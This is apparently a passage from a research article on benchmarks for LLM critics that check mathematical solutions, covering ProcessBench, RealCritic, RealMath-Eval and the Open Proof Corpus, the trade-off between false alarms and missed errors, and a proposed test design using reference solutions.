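ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 Llama and Qwen models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. They hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions and told them to check every step anyway. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed on its label, and discarded about 30%, probably including many of the hardest cases.

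According to the labels, 3.5% of the solutions with right answers in the GSM8K part contain a false step, compared with 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four. In total, 521 solutions have a right answer and bad reasoning, compared with 24 in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues.

The problems came with reference solutions, so researchers could reuse these 521 cases to see what a critic does when the reference supports a solution's answer but the solution's own steps don't. The other 1,179 solutions with right answers are valid throughout, so researchers could use them to measure false alarms. However, ProcessBench doesn't record which of them use a different method from the reference, so somebody would have to add that label. The existing labels may also slightly favour the reference's method, since the annotators could see it.

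The critics in the ProcessBench tests don't see a reference solution. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the best score, 87.9 out of 100. The scores in *LSR-Ben* (2026) are lower. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since.

These models are probably not worse critics than o1-mini. The two studies ran their tests differently. The first took a majority vote over eight runs and reported a score of 58.0 for Llama 3.3 70B, while the second averaged three runs and reported 52.6. Newer models may also apply stricter standards than the annotators did.

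*LSR-Ben* gives some evidence for this from its test set of 3,595 science and logic solutions. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the labelled error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions, compared with 24.3% for Gemini. Some of these early flags must be false alarms, but others could be real faults that the annotators let pass. Someone would have to read the flagged steps to tell which are which. The best average score on this test set was 64.4, again from Gemini, so errors outside mathematics seem harder to spot.

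*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) labels whole proofs instead of steps. Thirteen people with olympiad experience judged 5,062 proofs by six models. Each proof is labelled "correct" or "incorrect", with a short justification. A proof with small slips still counts as correct if it would earn at least 5 marks out of 7. When two people judged the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, so each would be wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes are independent.

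On 292 of these proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 89.3% of the time in a single run and 90.8% by majority vote over five runs. About 64% of the proofs were incorrect, so a judge that rejected everything would score 64%.

Dekoninck and colleagues also gave eight judges the reference solution. The judges' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues, who found that a reference made o3's marks more accurate. But they used a scale of 0 to 7, and a reference may help more with grading an incomplete proof than with giving a yes-or-no verdict.

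The small changes in accuracy could also hide larger, opposite changes in missed errors and false alarms. Separate error rates for good and bad proofs would show whether this happened. Labeling each good proof by its method would show whether the reference caused false alarms on those that use a different method from the reference.

One part of the corpus has problems with a known final answer, and Dekoninck and colleagues kept only the 438 solutions that reached it. These could serve as another test of whether a critic catches bad reasoning behind a right answer. Researchers could use the human judge's justifications to check whether the critic objects to the same thing.

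*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the one on SCRIT, labels only whether an answer is right. The critic reviews a solution and then corrects it, and the critique counts as good if the corrected solution has the right answer.

They chose this approach after asking graduate students to read critiques that Qwen2.5 72B had written. The critic's verdict was right 81.3% of the time, but 26.0% of all the critiques had the right verdict but poor analysis, such as missing the true error. Scoring by verdicts alone would have counted these critiques as good.

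RealCritic has 2,093 solutions, about half of them right, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. The best model, o1-mini, scored 65.6%. On graduate-level science questions, all six models scored below 50%, so changing nothing would have worked better.

This scoring doesn't suit a critic that has a reference, because the critic could copy the reference's answer into its correction. Like the correction tests for SCRIT, it also misses false alarms in which the critic replaces valid steps with other valid steps.

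### Real students' answers

Models wrote most of the answers in these collections. *RealMath-Eval* suggests that critics do worse on answers written by people. It contains 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 problems. Four models marked these answers with the reference solution and its marking scheme in the prompt, and also marked 224 model-written answers to the same problems. The table shows how often each model's mark differed from the human expert's by at least two marks.

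| Judge | Students' answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person marked 50 of the students' answers and was never two marks away from the first, so ambiguity in the marking scheme can't explain most of the gap. Untidy presentation doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers had a model rewrite 72 badly marked answers in textbook style without changing their content, and 64 were still at least two marks off. The researchers removed answers that were damaged when software transcribed the students' handwriting, but remaining transcription mistakes could have contributed to the gap.

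These rates count both marks that were too high and marks that were too low. In the four cases the paper describes in detail, the marks were all too high, and in two of them Gemini 3 Pro had identified the mistake. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but then credited later work on the wrong function and gave 11 marks out of 14. The expert gave 2. Another student checked only the first few terms of a sequence and left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both faults and gave 10 marks, while the expert gave 5.

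In these two cases the critic had already found the error, so asking it to do so wouldn't have helped. The disagreement was about how many marks to deduct. The prompt may have contributed, since it instructed the judge to focus on "mathematical understanding rather than formatting" and to give partial credit. A test should therefore record the error a critic identifies separately from the mark it gives.

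Gemini was at least two marks off on 64 answers, which the researchers also sorted by the main cause of the disagreement. The cause was how heavily to punish a mistake in 26 cases, a gap in the logic in 20, and skipped steps or unusual presentation in 18. No case fell into the category for valid alternative methods. Conformity bias therefore seems to have been a smaller problem than leniency for this judge, but the paper doesn't report how many students used an alternative method. If very few did, the bias had little opportunity to appear.

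### Fewer false alarms, more missed errors

A prompt that makes a critic more willing to accept unusual answers can also make it more willing to accept wrong ones. Suppose someone instructs the critic in the invented example to be generous towards other methods. It now accepts 90 of the 100 valid alternatives instead of 70, but flags only 70 of the 100 flawed answers instead of 85. Its accuracy rises from 83% to 85%, although it accepts twice as many flawed answers.

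Zeng and colleagues saw a similar change after adding three worked examples to the prompt. The share of correct solutions that Llama 3 70B accepted rose from 67.6% to 89.3%, but the share of wrong ones it flagged fell from 83.0% to 66.0%. For DeepSeek-V2, the first share rose from 60.1% to 88.2% and the second fell from 87.2% to 61.5%. The examples mostly made both models more lenient without making them much better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

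*RealMath-Eval* tested a prompt that encouraged generosity. If an answer was unclear, Gemini 3 Pro had to continue the student's reasoning and choose "the most charitable interpretation consistent with the student's text". The share of answers on which it was at least two marks off rose from 28.7% to 33.9%, or by about 12 answers. The rise is consistent with charity leading to leniency, but generosity can't be the whole explanation, because another prompt that told the judge to verify every step before marking raised the share to 34.8%. Chance may also explain some of the increase, since so few answers were involved.

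The right balance between the two error rates depends on what the critic is for. A teacher may prefer to let a few mistakes through rather than mark down a student's original solution. Somebody checking proofs before publishing them would probably rather have some correct proofs flagged than miss a mistake. Either user needs to know both rates to choose a prompt.

Asking separately about agreement and difference might avoid some of this trade-off, because the critic can report an unfamiliar method without being told to be more lenient about errors. A test would have to establish whether critics behave that way.

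### A test for the two questions

Such a test needs separate human labels for whether the reference supports each answer's conclusion, whether the answer's reasoning differs from the reference's, and where the first error is, if there is one. A different person should give each label, so that someone who has just marked a conclusion as contradicting the reference doesn't go looking for an error in the steps. VerifyBench already has human labels for conclusions, but only as correct or wrong.

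Researchers should report kappa between the human labellers for each question, because people might agree almost perfectly about conclusions and much less about whether two methods differ. In that case, a critic's low score on the second question could reflect an unclear definition, which researchers would need to fix before attributing the score to the critic.

Like the ProcessBench annotators, the people who look for errors may need the reference solution to understand a hard problem, but seeing it could bias them against other methods. One option is to show it to only half of them and compare how often the two halves reject the same alternative solutions.

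The answers should cover at least the groups in this table, which uses the space station problem. The correct total is 15 kitchens, and the false reference in the last two rows contains the error 5 × 3 = 18.

| Group | Reference's total | Answer | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, same method | 15 | 72 ÷ 3 = 24, 24 − 19 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15 | supports, same |
| Flawed, same method | 15 | 72 ÷ 3 = 24, 24 − 19 = 5, 5 × 3 = 16 | contradicts, same |
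| Valid alternative | 15 | 72 − 36 − 21 = 15 | supports, differs |
| Flawed alternative | 15 | 72 − 36 − 21 = 16 | contradicts, differs |
| Right answer, bad reasoning | 15 | 12 + 3 = 15 | supports, differs |
| Valid answer, false reference | 18 | 72 ÷ 3 = 24, 24 − 19 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15 | contradicts, same |
| Flawed answer, same false reference | 18 | 72 ÷ 3 = 24, 24 − 19 = 5, 5 × 3 = 18 | supports, same |

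The first four groups should come in sets of four answers to the same problem, and the two flawed answers in each set should contain the same type of error. Otherwise, a gap between methods could mean that the alternatives came from harder problems. Li and colleagues paired their solutions this way. A new test should go further by having people write the conventional solutions independently of the reference and by including alternatives that rely on a different idea. Some of the answers should come from real students.

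"Supports" is the right reply in the last row, even though the answer is wrong, because the prompt tells the critic to assume the reference is correct. The test should also count separately how often the critic reports doubts about false references and about correct ones, since a critic that questioned every reference would catch all the false ones.

A test also needs enough answers. In the invented example, the 25-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 35 points, so 100 answers of each kind are enough to show that a gap exists. Detecting a 5-point gap reliably would take several hundred of each kind. A better prompt might reduce the gap from 10 points to 5, and a small test could easily miss that improvement.

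The obvious baseline for the two-question prompt is a single prompt that asks for the first error and says that other methods are acceptable, tested with the same critic, answers and references. Testing versions that leave out one part would also help, much as Miao and colleagues compared SelfCheck with simpler versions. One version could ask only about the conclusion, and others could ask both questions in one call or in two, in either order.

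An ordinary critic accepts or flags each answer, but the reply "supports, differs" does neither, so a fair comparison needs a rule for turning replies into decisions. A simple rule would be to accept "supports, same", flag "contradicts", and check the steps of every answer marked "supports, differs". Researchers should count false alarms and missed errors only after that check. Otherwise, the two-question prompt could seem to have no false alarms on valid alternatives just because those answers had not yet been judged.

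The check also takes extra calls to the model, and extra calls can improve accuracy on their own. In Dekoninck and colleagues' test, a majority vote over five runs raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 70.6% to 75.0%. The single prompt should therefore be run a similar number of times, with a vote to combine the answers.

Each version of the prompt should be run several times on each answer. If a critic accepts 70% of the valid alternatives, it may accept the same 70 out of 100 every time, or it may accept each one in about 70% of runs. A majority vote would help in the second case but not in the first. Repeated runs alone don't show that a critic is right, because the critic can give the same wrong reply every time.

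The effect of rewording needs a similar check. Researchers could replace "differs" with "takes another route", or swap the order of the reference and the answer when asking about the reasoning, and count how many replies change. They should choose the final wording on one set of problems and report results on another, because a prompt adjusted to suit particular problems will look better on those problems than on new ones. Dekoninck and colleagues kept the problems in their training and test sets separate for the same reason.

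Deciding in advance what counts as success would also help. For example, the two-question version might have to halve false alarms on valid alternative solutions while missing at most two more flawed answers per hundred. If it fell short, the single prompt would be the better choice because it is simpler and costs less to run.
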